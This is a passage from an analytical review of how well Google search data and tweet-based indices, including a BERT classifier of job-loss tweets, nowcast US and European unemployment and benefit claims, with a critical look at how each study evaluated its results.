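| Declaration dates | None | 1.75 |
| PRISM | Whole week | 1.62 |
| Scott and Varian's model | Whole week | 1.28 |

Models that used more search terms and more days of data predicted claims better than the declaration dates did, but they made their predictions several days later. Larson and Sinclair's finding therefore applies to an early nowcast from a single term and does not show that searches in general were worse predictors. An RMSE of 1.28 million is still large, at about a quarter of average weekly claims in that period, which were about 5 million.

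Scott and Varian's model soon lost its advantage, and from mid-June to mid-July it was less accurate than repeating last week's count. PRISM beat that naive forecast in all six three-week periods to 18 July. Yi and colleagues say that PRISM was the best of the five methods in five of those periods, but their table shows four. The table has no row for PRISM without searches, so it doesn't show how much the searches helped. Much of PRISM's success from April onwards may come from its use of past claims, which were informative again by then.

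### European searches and the monthly rate

The European Union has no weekly count of claims for all its members, so researchers at its Joint Research Centre used the monthly unemployment rate instead. In *Googling Unemployment During the Pandemic*, Caperna, Colagrossi and colleagues (2020) started from Google's "unemployment" topic, which groups searches with the same meaning across languages, and then gathered related searches in each of the 27 countries, more than 2,000 in all.

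For most countries, adding the topic alone did not significantly improve on an AR model. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, improved accuracy in many more countries after uninformative search terms were removed. The models needed the first 36 months of data for training, and the data end in March 2020, so the test period falls almost entirely before the pandemic and provides little evidence about it.

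Caperna and colleagues measured only searches during the pandemic. They combined the best terms in each country into a daily index and compared countries before and after their lockdowns. The index rose by about 30 per cent and stayed high for more than five weeks. They doubt that many people lost their jobs immediately, so they attribute the rise mainly to fear of unemployment. If that is right, a model that treated these searches as a sign of current unemployment would have overestimated it.

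### How much of the average gain comes from the pandemic

The largest gains reported for any search-based forecast of claims come from Borup, Rapach and Schütte (2021), in *Now- and Backcasting Initial Claims with High-Dimensional Daily Internet Search-Volume Data*. They used daily searches for 103 terms, selected using data from before their test began in 2015. Each prediction used the latest seven days of searches for every term and one past value of claims, a total of 722 predictors. They fitted five models, a mix of penalised regressions and neural networks, to ten years of data at a time, and also averaged the models' predictions.

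For unadjusted claims from January 2015 to early August 2020, the averaged prediction made ten days before the release had an RMSE 25 per cent lower than the AR benchmark's. The RMSE was 41 per cent lower seven days before the release and 57 per cent lower three days before, when the searches covered the whole week. The best single model reduced the RMSE by 63 per cent.

These percentages almost entirely reflect the pandemic, because RMSE squares the errors. The benchmark had an RMSE of 352,507 over about 290 weeks. A naive forecast that repeated the previous week's count would have missed by 2.6 million in the week ending 21 March 2020 and by 2.9 million in the next. Two errors of that size would account for more than 40 per cent of the benchmark's total squared error. The roughly 270 weeks before the surge would account for less than 1 per cent if the benchmark's typical error in those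 weeks was about 28,000, the same as the naive forecast's in 2017–2019. A search model that was useless throughout those five years could therefore still have shown nearly the same gain.

Borup and colleagues found that none of their models was significantly more accurate than the benchmark when claims were at their pre-crisis average, but that the models' advantage grew as claims rose. Their test could easily have missed a small gain, though, so PRISM's 10 per cent gain for 2017–2019 is a better guide to what searches add in normal times.

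The benchmark also made the models look better during the crisis, because it greatly overpredicted claims in early April, after the first jump. Larson and Sinclair's AR model, which used logarithms and three past weeks, was only 6 per cent too high by 11 April. This difference may be one reason why Borup and colleagues found such large gains from searches while Larson and Sinclair found none on average.

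A single episode can show that searches respond within days when millions of people lose their jobs, and that they predict the direction of claims correctly when past claims do not, but not how many claims a given rise in searches implies. The 50 states are not separate tests, because the same shock hit all of them within a few weeks.

In the penalised regressions that Borup and colleagues fitted to data up to the end of 2019, the previous week's claims were the most important predictor. Once the data included the pandemic, the regression for predicting claims three days before their release gave past claims no weight and used only searches, mostly those from the Saturday. A ten-year window would keep March 2020 in the data until 2030.

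The earlier relation between searches and claims may no longer hold. In June 2023 the Chicago Fed noted that claims had edged up for several months while searches had hardly moved. Based on the earlier relation, it advised some scepticism about the increase in claims. But it added that people who had dealt with the benefit system during the pandemic might now search differently, which would make searches less reliable than claims.

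## Predicting benefit claims from tweets: phrase counts and language classifiers

A search index cannot separate people who have lost a job from people who are curious about unemployment. Tweets have text, an author and a date, so researchers can try to count only the people who say they are out of work. The earliest studies of tweets and benefit claims counted fixed phrases. Later teams trained language models to recognise statements about being out of work in any wording, and one team reports much larger gains in accuracy.

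### Turning ten phrases into one index

Antenucci, Cafarella and colleagues (2014), in *Using Social Media to Measure Labor Market Flows*, used 19.3 billion tweets, about a tenth of all those posted from July 2011 to early November 2013. They decided against having a computer select the word sequences that best followed the official figures, because about a billion four-word sequences occurred at least 20 times and there were only about 120 weeks of claims to compare them with. In an early trial, none of the 100 phrases that correlated best with unemployment had any plausible connection to it.

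The team therefore listed phrases it expected people to use about losing a job, added misspellings such as "layed off", and checked what the phrases matched. Phrases of the form "lost … work" came mostly from people with computer problems. "Let go" and "sacked" appeared far too often to refer only to jobs. Ten signals remained: "axed", "canned", "downsized", "outsourced", "pink slip", "lost job", "fired" from a job, "been fired", "laid off" and "unemployment". Together they matched 2.4 million tweets, about one in 8,000.

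"Unemployment" and its variants made up roughly two-fifths of the matches, but people also use these words to discuss the news. The words appeared about a third more often in weeks when the Bureau of Labor Statistics published the monthly unemployment rate. The team estimated this effect with a regression and subtracted it.

Ten overlapping series are too many for a regression on so few weeks, so the team combined them by principal component analysis. This method replaces the ten series with weighted sums of them. Let s₁ₜ to s₁₀ₜ be the frequencies of the ten signals in week t, each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first component is:

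Fₜ = w₁ s₁ₜ + w₂ s₂ₜ + … + w₁₀ s₁₀ₜ

The method chooses the weights w₁ to w₁₀, without using benefit claims, so that this one series captures as much of the signals' joint variation as possible. The first component captured 43 per cent of the variation. It correlated at 0.83 with "laid off" and 0.78 with "lost job", but at −0.11 with "pink slip". The number of tweets containing "pink slip" had jumped in December 2012, probably because a footwear brand had just launched an advertising campaign with that name.

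A regression then converts the component into a number of claims. For the whole period, in thousands of seasonally adjusted claims, it is:

index = 368.26 + 4.70 Fₜ

A component value of 5 therefore gives an index of about 392,000 claims. To imitate a forecaster, the team re-estimated the weights and the regression every week from July 2012, using only the data available by that week.

The regression for the whole period had an adjusted R-squared of 0.59. The weekly index had an RMSE of 21,900 against the preliminary claims figures and 19,200 against the revised ones. Adding three more components made the index slightly less accurate.

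Claims and the tweet component both trended downwards over these years, which improves the fit. A comparison with an autoregressive model is more informative. The model using only last week's claims had an adjusted R-squared of 0.57, and adding the tweet component raised it to 0.65. This reduces the typical error by about 10 per cent, but only on the data the team used to fit the model.

The index also avoided a distortion in the official count. In September 2013 reported claims fell sharply, partly because California was updating its computer system, but the index showed no such fall. The evidence from the government shutdown that October is less clear, because Antenucci and colleagues write in one section that the job-loss index rose during the first two weeks and in another that it fell.

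### What explaining 15 to 20 per cent of the error means

The best-known result of the Michigan study concerns professional economists. Bloomberg surveys about 50 of them before each release of claims, and the median answer is the consensus forecast. Antenucci and colleagues tested whether the gap between their index and the consensus helped to predict the consensus forecast's error. For the preliminary figures, in thousands of claims, they estimated:

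claims − consensus = −9.41 + 0.72 × (index − consensus) + error

Suppose that economists expect 350,000 claims and the index is 370,000. The equation then predicts that claims will exceed the consensus by about 5,000.

The equation explains about 15 per cent of the variance of the economists' errors for the preliminary figures. The matching equation for revised figures explains 19 or 20 per cent, depending on the version. More than three-quarters of the variance in the errors remains unexplained in both cases. Because variance is based on squared errors, correcting the consensus in this way would reduce the RMSE by a smaller proportion, 8 to 11 per cent.

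Even that is probably too favourable, because the team estimated the coefficients −9.41 and 0.72 on the same weeks that the equation explains. For the first year, it had also fitted the index itself to that year's claims. The tweet component contributes less in another of the paper's regressions, which adds it to the consensus. Adjusted R-squared rises from 0.64 to 0.66 for preliminary claims and from 0.67 to 0.71 for revised claims, so the component removes about 6 and 12 per cent of the unexplained variance, respectively. The index also used tweets up to Saturday, whereas Bloomberg's consensus is available on Friday morning.

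The researchers put a new prediction online every week, and its record after 2014 is a stricter test than these regressions.

### Mood, and general talk about unemployment

Proserpio, Counts and Jain (2016), in *The Psychology of Job Loss*, used phrases only to find people, then studied their other tweets. They identified 51,158 users who had tweeted "I got laid off" or "I lost my job", and 180,594 who had announced a new job. Raters who checked 1,000 of the job-loss tweets judged that 87 per cent were about the author's own job. The team then counted words from standard lists for sadness, anxiety, tentativeness and other states. In the three months after losing a job, people used about 39 per cent more words for sadness than their own average.

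The team used these word frequencies to predict the US unemployment rate one month ahead, from January 2014 to April 2015. The predictions had RMSEs of 0.21 to 0.37 percentage points, compared with 0.40 for an AR benchmark and 0.42 to 0.86 for simple counts of the job tweets.

There are several reasons to doubt this result. It covers only 16 predictions. The benchmark's error is more than twice that of D'Amuri and Marcucci's best models without search data, even though those models had to predict the rate through a recession. Proserpio and colleagues also chose the word lists using all 39 months of data, including nearly all the months they predicted. And the words of randomly chosen users predicted unemployment about as well as those of people who had lost jobs. Unemployment was falling steadily at the time, so any word whose use was slowly rising or falling could have appeared to predict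 it.

*Blending search queries with social media data to improve forecasts* predicts weekly claims that are not seasonally adjusted. It extends PRISM, the model that Yi and colleagues built for search data, and tests it in four overlapping periods between 2010 and 2020. Across the four periods and four horizons, from the current week to three weeks ahead, adding the frequencies of "unemployed", "unemployment" and "unemployment rate" in tweets to a version that uses only past claims reduced the RMSE in 10 of 16 comparisons, by at most 3.3 per cent. It increased the RMSE in the other six, by up to 1.9 per cent.

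Most of the improvement in claims forecasts that the paper's abstract attributes to Twitter data comes from adding moving averages and rates of change to the model. Searches had a larger effect on the nowcasts. Adding them to the original model reduced the RMSE by 8 to 25 per cent in three periods and increased it by 13 per cent in the fourth. Despite the title, none of the national models used searches and tweets together.

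The three terms in that study may be poor choices, since people also use them to comment on the news. Better results would require counting tweets about the writer's own job, and searching for fixed phrases finds only some of those.

### Training a model to recognise job loss

A classifier is a model that assigns a text to a category. Aizenman, Brennan and colleagues (2023) built one at the Federal Reserve for *Measuring Job Loss during the Pandemic Recession in Real Time*. They used transfer learning, which meant taking a neural network already trained on other text and training it further to identify tweets about job loss. They then used the classifier to produce a daily index.

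The index helped to predict official monthly flows into unemployment even in models that already included weekly benefit claims. This is a demanding test, because claims are already a fast official measure of job loss. The results were strongest during the pandemic recession, when claims were an imperfect guide because state offices had received far more applications than they could process on time.

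Lee, Tonneau and colleagues aimed to predict the claims themselves, in the largest study of this kind. They collected 15.7 billion tweets from 31.5 million users whose profiles gave a location in the United States, almost a tenth of the country's population. They started from a random tenth of all tweets, kept the American users and added the people those users mentioned. According to *Supplementary Information for Can Social Media Reliably Estimate Unemployment?*, they dropped retweets. They also dropped near-identical replies to holiday cash giveaways because the replies could produce false spikes in estimated unemployment.

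The team compared two ways of finding unemployed users. The simpler one searches for any of 75 expressions, such as "I just lost my job" or "I need a job". It resembles the Michigan method but counts more personal statements and does not use principal components. The other is JoblessBERT, a classifier named after BERT, a family of language models that convert text into numbers that reflect its words in context.

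Statements of this kind are so rare that labelling random tweets would yield very few examples. The team used active learning instead, in which the model helps to choose what people label next:

1. They drew tweets containing job-related words, and paid online workers to judge whether each author was unemployed. This gave 4,506 labelled tweets.
2. They trained a version of BERT on those tweets to give any new tweet a score between 0 and 1.
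3. They used the model to pick further tweets for labelling, including wordings unlike those it had already seen, and trained it again.
4. They repeated this for 13 rounds, which added 4,332 tweets, and trained the final model on all 8,838.

JoblessBERT gives "I am unemployed" a score of 0.99, but "My brother doesn't have a job" only 0.23. It also detects wordings that a list of phrases is unlikely to include, such as "needa job" and "they cut me loose".

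The team measured precision and recall on 3,546 labelled tweets. The phrases had a precision of 93.1 per cent and a recall of 29.3 per cent. At the same precision, JoblessBERT had a recall of 76.5 per cent. In a sample containing 1,000 tweets in which people disclose that they are unemployed, the phrases would find 293 of them and wrongly flag about 22 others, while JoblessBERT would find 765 and wrongly flag about 57.

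On the full data, JoblessBERT found nearly 13 times as many unemployed users as the phrases did, which is hard to reconcile with a recall only 2.6 times as high. The labelled tweets may contain more standard phrases than Twitter as a whole, which would put the phrases' true recall below 29 per cent. Alternatively, JoblessBERT may make more mistakes on ordinary tweets than on the labelled ones. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

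The users JoblessBERT found were more typical of the unemployed than those found by matching phrases. A line relating each state's share of these users to its share of unemployed Americans would have a slope of 1 if the two rose in proportion. The slope was 0.86 for JoblessBERT and 0.38 for the phrases. Both methods overrepresented people under 20.

### Reweighting users to match the labour force

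The simplest index is the share of active users who disclosed in the past seven days that they were unemployed. An active user is anyone who tweeted at least once in that time. Because Twitter users are younger than the labour force, this share gives too much weight to young people. Lee and colleagues corrected for this by post-stratification.

They divided users into 408 groups, using four age brackets, two sexes and 51 areas (the states and the District of Columbia). For group g, let N be the number of active users, U the number who disclosed unemployment and L the size of the labour force according to official data. The reweighted index is:

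index = (L₁ × U₁/N₁ + L₂ × U₂/N₂ + … + L₄₀₈ × U₄₀₈/N₄₀₈) ÷ (L₁ + L₂ + … + L₄₀₈)

The calculation finds the disclosure rate within each group, then averages those rates, weighting each by the number of workers the group represents. An invented example with two groups shows the effect.

| Group | Active users | Users disclosing unemployment | Rate | Share of labour force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 800,000 | 1,600 | 0.20% | 25% |
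| 30 and over | 200,000 | 1,200 | 0.60% | 75% |

Without weights, the index is 0.28 per cent, because 2,800 of a million users disclose unemployment. With weights, it is 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.50 per cent.

The method assumes that Twitter users in a demographic group resemble the rest of that group. If unemployed people over 40 seldom tweet about being unemployed, the index still counts too few of them, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot correct for this. They also had to infer age and sex from users' profiles, and made many errors in age. Where a user had no profile picture, they drew the missing details at random from those of other users.

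### A forecast for every day

Lee and colleagues predict each week's claims daily for two weeks before the official release, as more information becomes available. Day 0 is the Sunday just after the week ends, and the official figure comes out on day 4. The dates below are for the week ending 21 March 2020. The last column gives the average error of a baseline model without tweets over all weeks from 2020 to 2022, as a share of the standard deviation of claims.

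| Day | Date | New information | Baseline RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | Thursday 12 March | Claims for the week ending 7 March | 0.67 |
| −3 | Thursday 19 March | Claims for the week ending 14 March | 0.46 |
| −2 | Friday 20 March | Economists' consensus forecast | 0.43 |
| 4 | Thursday 26 March | Official figure for the target week | – |

The full model is a distributed-lag regression. From day −2 it takes this form:

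claims = c + seven daily values of the tweet index + recent weeks' claims + γ × consensus

Each daily value and each past week has its own coefficient. The consensus is missing before day −2, and the latest week of claims is missing before day −3. The baseline is the same equation without the tweet index. The team estimated every model on the previous four years of data, starting with 2016–2019, and tested it on the 156 weeks from 2020 to 2022. After May 2020, they allowed separate coefficients for the 14 weeks at the start of the pandemic so that those weeks would not determine the forecasts for years afterwards.

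The next table shows how much each tweet index reduced the baseline's RMSE, on average over the two weeks before release.

| | Phrases | JoblessBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted index | 29.1% | 38.6% |
| Reweighted index | 28.5% | 54.3% |

Reweighting did not improve the phrase index, but it reduced JoblessBERT's remaining error by about a quarter. This is puzzling if the weights are meant to correct for who uses Twitter, since both indices come from the same users. JoblessBERT finds far more matches than the phrases do, which may explain the difference. Dividing the few phrase matches among 408 groups leaves many groups with almost none, so their rates are mostly noise, and the weights amplify that noise in groups with few users and many workers.

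A regression corrects any index that is always too low by the same proportion, so weights can improve a forecast only by changing how the index moves over time, for example when layoffs spread to groups that tweet less.

### How strong is the 54 per cent?

The 54.3 per cent figure compares the method with a baseline that uses the economists' consensus on only six of the 14 days, although according to the abstract the method consistently outperforms the industry's average forecast. On the first seven days, the baseline has neither the consensus nor the latest week's claims. Only the results from Friday onwards can show whether tweets improve on the economists' forecasts.

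The gain extends beyond the earliest days. On day −10, JoblessBERT's error was about the same as the baseline's on day 0, which implies a reduction of roughly 36 per cent. The average reduction was 54 per cent, so the reduction must have been larger on some later days.

A more serious problem is that the consensus appears to forecast a different series from the one being predicted. Lee and colleagues predict claims without seasonal adjustment, but economists forecast the adjusted number, so Antenucci and colleagues compared Bloomberg's consensus with adjusted claims. This mismatch may be one reason why adding the consensus lowered the baseline's RMSE by only about 7 per cent.

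The baseline also has no seasonal terms, so it does not model the usual January rise in claims. Yi and colleagues found that adding a seasonal pattern greatly improves a model of past claims in ordinary weeks, so a seasonal baseline would have been much harder to beat.

The pandemic also strongly affects the average. Lee and colleagues put the jump in claims in the week ending 21 March 2020 at 4.1 standard deviations, which makes one standard deviation about 650,000 claims. At that value, the baseline's RMSE on the last days before release was about 280,000, and its error of 2.57 million in that week would account for more than half of its total squared error over three years. This share is approximate because other conversions in the paper imply different standard deviations, but the national gain would be smaller without that week.

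Some results do point to a gain outside the crisis. JoblessBERT was more accurate than the baseline in each of the three years. Its error was only 15 per cent larger in the quarter of weeks with the fewest Google searches for "unemployment" than in the quarter with the most, so it does not depend on unemployment being in the news. But the baseline has no seasonal pattern, and this omission reduces its accuracy most in weeks with few searches.

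Finally, the team tested whether tweets add information beyond search data. Adding a Google Trends index of unemployment-related searches improved the national baseline, but JoblessBERT was still significantly more accurate. This shows that tweets contain information that the search index lacks. The test would have been stronger against the best search models for claims, which weight many search terms separately.

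### March 2020 and what economists expected

Lee and colleagues present the week ending 21 March 2020 as a stress test. On 20 March, their consensus model predicted 0.33 million claims, the phrase model 2.32 million and JoblessBERT 2.66 million. The actual count was 2.90 million. By 25 March, the day before the release, JoblessBERT's prediction had risen to 2.80 million, while the supplement still lists the consensus forecast as 0.33 million.

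Economists expected far more than 0.33 million by then. The median forecast in Bloomberg's own survey was 1.5 million, according to a *USA Today* report in KFF Health News' *Nearly 3.3 Million People Filed For Unemployment Benefits Last Week*. Economists in a Reuters poll expected 1 million, with estimates of up to 4 million, according to Citi Business News' *U.S. weekly jobless claims surge to 3.28 million* (2020). A third survey, by Action Economics, had a median of 800,000 and a mean of 1.157 million, according to Haver Analytics' *U.S. Initial Claims for Unemployment Insurance Soar to Record 3.3 Million* (2020).

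Economists' forecasts of jobless claims varied widely. Fox 5 DC's *US unemployment claims shatter record as coronavirus hammers economy* (2020) gives a range of 1 to 2.25 million, while the highest projection in Bloomberg Law's *U.S. Jobless Claims Jump to 3.28 Million, Quadruple Prior Record* (2020) was 4.4 million. When forecasts differ this much, the median is a poor summary of what economists believed.

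All these reports compare the forecasts with the seasonally adjusted figure. In its 26 March release, the Department of Labor gave that figure as 3,283,000 and the unadjusted count as 2,898,450. The table compares each forecast with the matching series, adjusted or unadjusted. It includes Williams's search-based forecast, the only internet forecast published before the release.

| Forecast | Series | Predicted (millions) | Actual (millions) | Error |
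|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus model, Lee and colleagues | Unadjusted | 0.33 | 2.90 | −89% |
| Action Economics median | Adjusted | 0.80 | 3.28 | −76% |
| Reuters poll | Adjusted | 1.0 | 3.28 | −70% |
| Bloomberg median | Adjusted | 1.5 | 3.28 | −54% |
| Williams, 23 March | Unadjusted | 1.6 | 2.90 | −45% |
| Phrases, 20 March | Unadjusted | 2.32 | 2.90 | −20% |
| Phrases, 25 March | Unadjusted | 2.52 | 2.90 | −13% |
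| JoblessBERT, 20 March | Unadjusted | 2.66 | 2.90 | −8% |
| JoblessBERT, 25 March | Unadjusted | 2.80 | 2.90 | −3% |

The 0.33 million may fairly represent what economists expected on Friday morning, but by the eve of the release it was five days out of date, whereas the tweets ran up to that day. Using the later surveys reduces the economists' error from 89 per cent to between 54 and 76 per cent, which is still well above that of the tweet models.

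However, nobody could have made JoblessBERT's forecast at the time. Lee and colleagues trained the classifier on tweets posted before December 2020, which workers labelled between January and July 2021. The classifier could therefore have learned expressions that people began to use only during the pandemic. The forecast reconstructs what such a model might have predicted, and the researchers already knew what had happened when they made it.

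The phrase model needed no labelled tweets, and it counts ordinary expressions that people used long before 2020, yet it still came within 20 per cent of the count on the Friday. Hindsight in the classifier's training therefore cannot explain most of the success, though it may also have influenced the design that both models share.

The result is a remarkable extrapolation. The relation between tweets and claims apparently held when claims were more than ten times their usual level, while Williams's relation between searches and claims did not. The result covers only one week, so it would be unwise to count on the same accuracy in the next crisis.

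### States, cities and the size of the sample

The team also estimated separate models for each state and for 45 cities. No consensus forecast exists for these areas, so the baseline is an AR model. This avoids the mismatch between adjusted and unadjusted claims, but the baseline still lacks a seasonal pattern.

Averaged over the two weeks before release, JoblessBERT reduced the baseline's error by 36.2 per cent in the states and 23.0 per cent in the cities. Compared with the phrase model, the reductions were 20.6 and 8.4 per cent. When the team added each state's Google searches to the baseline, JoblessBERT's advantage in the states fell from 36.2 to 28.4 per cent. Searches and tweets therefore share some information, but most of the gain from tweets remains.

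JoblessBERT's forecasts from the day before the release had an average RMSE of 0.45 standard deviations in the states and 0.73 in the cities. Predicting the average for every week would give an RMSE of 1. Measured by R-squared, the forecasts explain about 80 per cent of the variation in a typical state but less than half in a typical city. They were more accurate in cities where more people use Twitter and where claims change more.

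Official claims figures for ten of the cities, including Austin and San Antonio, come out less than once a week. The team predicted claims in these cities with coefficients from the state's model and with the state's past claims. The errors were about as large as in cities with weekly data, which suggests that tweets could fill gaps in local statistics.

Local tweets can also expose mistakes in official data. In one week of May 2020, Connecticut reported that claims had jumped from 36,148 to 298,680, then corrected the new figure to 30,046 a week later. The JoblessBERT index showed no jump, which gave a reason to doubt the official figure before the correction, as the Michigan index had during California's computer problems.

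All these results depend on a very large number of users. When Lee and colleagues discarded half of their users at random, JoblessBERT's national error rose by 44.3 per cent, which would shrink its error reduction relative to the baseline from 54 to about 34 per cent. Halving a random sample increases its sampling error by 41 per cent, so most of the model's error looks like sampling noise, even with all 31.5 million users.

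Choosing the users carefully avoids most of this loss. Keeping only the half most likely to disclose unemployment, judged by their age, sex, state, number of friends and number of posts, raised the error by only 13.1 per cent. But half the sample is still nearly 16 million people, and Twitter has severely restricted access to its data since 2023.

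## Nowcasts run in public after their methods were published

Lee and colleagues' forecast for March 2020 is retrospective, like nearly all published results for search and tweet data. A researcher who tests a model on past data can change the search terms, the lags or the test period after seeing the errors, which is impossible with a forecast posted online before the official release. The forecaster also had to use the data available that day, including provisional claims figures and whichever sample of searches Google supplied. If every old forecast stays online, readers can also see which ones failed.

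Evidence from public nowcasts builds up slowly. A nowcast of a monthly rate gives only twelve results a year, and in most months the rate hardly changes, so repeating the last figure works almost as well.

### The Michigan job-loss index after 2014

Antenucci and colleagues put their index of job-loss tweets on a public website when their paper appeared in March 2014, and updated it every week. The paper's data ended in early November 2013, so every later week tested the index on data that the paper had not used.

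Conrad, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues report in *Social Media as an Alternative to Surveys of Opinions About the Economy* that the index followed initial claims closely from 2011 but began to diverge from them in mid-2014. The two still did not agree when they wrote in 2019. The index therefore matched new claims figures for only about eight months. Conrad and colleagues, most of whom also worked at the University of Michigan, give no error figures. The index's own team does not appear to have published an explanation for the divergence, and it is unclear when the weekly updates ended.

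The University of Michigan's article *Twitter, Big Data, and Job Numbers* is much more favourable. It describes the index as more accurate than the government's figures when the two differed, and cites computer problems that delayed claims in California. Those delays could explain a short gap but not one that lasted for years, because a backlog in one state would soon clear.

An index whose level has drifted may still pick up some weekly changes in claims, but it is risky to use. If the index is 50,000 above the economists' consensus and the consensus is exactly right, the equation that Antenucci and colleagues estimated for correcting the consensus would make the forecast about 27,000 too high.

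One possible reason for the divergence is that part of the earlier agreement came only from claims and job-loss tweets both trending downward until 2013. Who used Twitter and how they wrote about work may also have changed.

Conrad and colleagues examined a similar failure in more detail. In 2010 O'Connor and colleagues had reported that the mood of tweets containing the word "jobs" correlated at 0.64 with the University of Michigan's index of consumer sentiment in 2008 and 2009. To get the highest correlation, they averaged the tweets' mood over 30 days and compared it with survey answers from 50 days later. For a similar index from the polling company Gallup, the best lag was 20 days.

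The relation with consumer sentiment held until 2011 and then disappeared. Conrad and colleagues looked separately at tweets that were actually about employment and tried newer measures of mood, but neither restored the relation. They also found that the choice of lag and averaging period could change the results considerably. They concluded that there was no evidence the original relation was more than chance. The job-loss index was better founded, since its phrases were chosen for their meaning, but it too was based on only a few years of data.

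### Daily forecasts for the European Union

*ETLAnow* (Tuhkuri, 2016) describes a more ambitious public system, which the Research Institute of the Finnish Economy (ETLA) ran with economists from institutes across Europe. Every morning a program fetched the latest Google searches and official figures and published unemployment forecasts for all 28 countries then in the European Union. In May, for example, the latest official rates were for March, and the forecasts ran to August.

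The team used the model Tuhkuri had tested on American data. Local economists chose the search terms, in 22 languages. The team asked them to consider what someone in their country would search for after losing a job, and to avoid choosing terms just because they had fitted past data well.

Even so, the indices differed greatly in how well they followed unemployment. Tuhkuri gives correlations for 24 of the countries from January 2004 to September 2015. They were highest in Poland (0.92), Ireland (0.79) and Hungary (0.77), and close to zero in Bulgaria, Lithuania and the United Kingdom. They were negative in Belgium, Germany and Croatia, where people tended to search more for these terms when unemployment was lower. A regression can still use such an index by giving it a negative coefficient, but the economists had chosen the terms because they expected searches to rise with unemployment.

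These correlations mostly reflect long trends, so they are weak evidence on whether searches improve a forecast. Tuhkuri also ran Granger tests that allowed for Google data being available a month before the official rate. In 18 of the 24 countries, searches helped to predict unemployment at the 5 per cent significance level. But the effect was small. In a regression that pooled the countries, the previous month's unemployment rate accounted for most of the prediction. A one-point rise in the search index went with an unemployment rate about 0.08 per cent higher, less than a fifth of the effect in Tuhkuri's national American model. At an unemployment rate of 8 per cent, a ten-point rise in the index would add only 0.06 percentage points in the same month.

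ETLAnow's design made its forecasts easy to check. For each month, it saved the forecast as of the day before the official release, and anyone could download these saved forecasts. But Tuhkuri's report doesn't give their forecast errors and leaves the assessment of accuracy for later.

Anyone scoring that archive would need to separate the live forecasts from the simulated ones, which the website also offered back to 2004 and which are ordinary tests on past data. The live forecasts may come from several versions of the model, because the team planned to improve the search terms as it learned more.

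### A monthly series for Turkey

A public nowcast should be most useful where official figures are slow to appear, as they were in Turkey. Bolívar and colleagues, economists at the bank BBVA, published their Turkish nowcast monthly on Bloomberg's data service. In October 2019 they predicted that unemployment had roughly stabilised from August to October, after a year of increases. Each predicted monthly change was less than 1.5 per cent of the rate, or about 0.2 percentage points at a rate of 14 per cent.

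The accuracy figures in their paper come from past data, not from the Bloomberg series. The best model's RMSE was 28 per cent lower than that of an ARIMA model, a relative of the AR model that uses only past unemployment. The tests used 49 overlapping eight-year windows, each followed by three months of predictions, and the predictions covered April 2015 to June 2019.

Any part of the 28 per cent reduction in error could come from industrial production and capacity utilisation (how fully factories use their equipment), which Bolívar and colleagues included in their model but which the ARIMA model lacked. They treat the result as confirmation that the Google data are useful. A version with the two economic indicators but without searches would have shown how much the searches added. An ordinary linear regression with the same inputs as their model reduced the error by almost as much, 26.5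 per cent, so the choice of statistical method made little difference.

### Searches in the Chicago Fed's indicators

The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago runs the most prominent current system that uses search data. It launched the system, called the Labor Market Indicators, on 23 September 2025 (Chicago Fed, 2025). The indicators include a forecast of the next official US unemployment rate, which the bank first releases seven to ten days before the official report and updates one or two days before it.

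Brave, Henken and colleagues (2026), in *The Chicago Fed Labor Market Indicators*, explain the method:

1. They collect 13 series, including benefit claims, job postings, surveys, the economists' consensus and a weekly index of Google searches on the topic of unemployment.
2. They combine these into two summary series that best match two official rates: how fast employed people lose or leave their jobs (s), and how fast unemployed people find work or stop looking (f).
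3. They calculate the unemployment rate that would eventually result if both rates stayed the same, which is s ÷ (s + f).
4. They use the change in that rate to predict the change in the official one, and pull the prediction towards no change.

With invented monthly rates of 2 per cent for s and 40 per cent for f, the third step gives 2 ÷ 42, or 4.8 per cent. If s rises to 2.2 per cent, the result rises to 5.2 per cent. The official rate would move towards that level over the following months.

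Google searches are among the four series with the largest loadings, which measure how closely each series moves with the two summary series. The others are initial claims, the share of insured workers receiving benefits, and a consumer survey about how easy it is to find a job. Together the four account for about 80 per cent of the variation in the inputs that the model captures, partly because they have longer histories than most of the other nine series, which begin in late 2020 or early 2021. This figure doesn't measure how much the four contribute to the forecast's accuracy. The model uses no index of tweets or other posts.

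Brave and colleagues tested the model on the months from January 2018 to March 2026, except the last quarter of 2025. Errors are in percentage points. JOLTS is the official survey of hiring and layoffs.

| Forecast | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Full model, with official data as first published | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Model without the consensus | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| Bloomberg consensus | 0.23 | 0.72 |
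| Model without the consensus, claims and JOLTS | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| No change from last month | 0.30 | 1.13 |

The model beats the economists even without their forecast as an input. If claims and JOLTS are also removed, it does worse than the economists and only slightly better than assuming no change. This reduced model still includes Google searches, and in spring 2020 it had little else besides consumer surveys, because most of the private series did not exist yet. Searches and surveys therefore captured only a small part of the rise in unemployment. The test never removes only the searches, so it does not show how much they add to claims.

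The pandemic dominates these figures too. The unemployment rate jumped by about 10 percentage points in April 2020, and that month accounts for more than four-fifths of the squared error of the no-change forecast. Brave and colleagues found that their model was significantly more accurate than the consensus for just under two years around the pandemic, but statistically equal to it in more normal times.

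A live record would be better evidence than this table, as an earlier version of the model shows. The Chicago Fed's *Blending Traditional and Alternative Labor Market Data with CHURN* (2025) reported an MAE of 0.20 for that version from January 2018 to April 2025, against 0.24 for the consensus. Ten months later, the revised model had an MAE of 0.14 over nearly the same months. The revision added three series and may well be a real improvement, but the economists already knew which months the first version had missed when they made it.

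The live record is short. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published only 14 new monthly rates between the launch and early December 2026, and the evaluation by Brave and colleagues reconstructs past forecasts instead of scoring the ones the bank had released. According to the Chicago Fed, each forecast comes with a range that should contain the official rate half the time and a wider one that should contain it 68 per cent of the time, so readers can eventually check those percentages against the official rates.

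Private data suggested a gradual increase from the second half of 2024 in the number of people losing or leaving their jobs, but official data, mainly initial claims, kept the model's estimate low. Brave and colleagues consider the difference worth monitoring, but many of the private series are too short to show how well they predict changes in the labour market.

### The missing figures of autumn 2025

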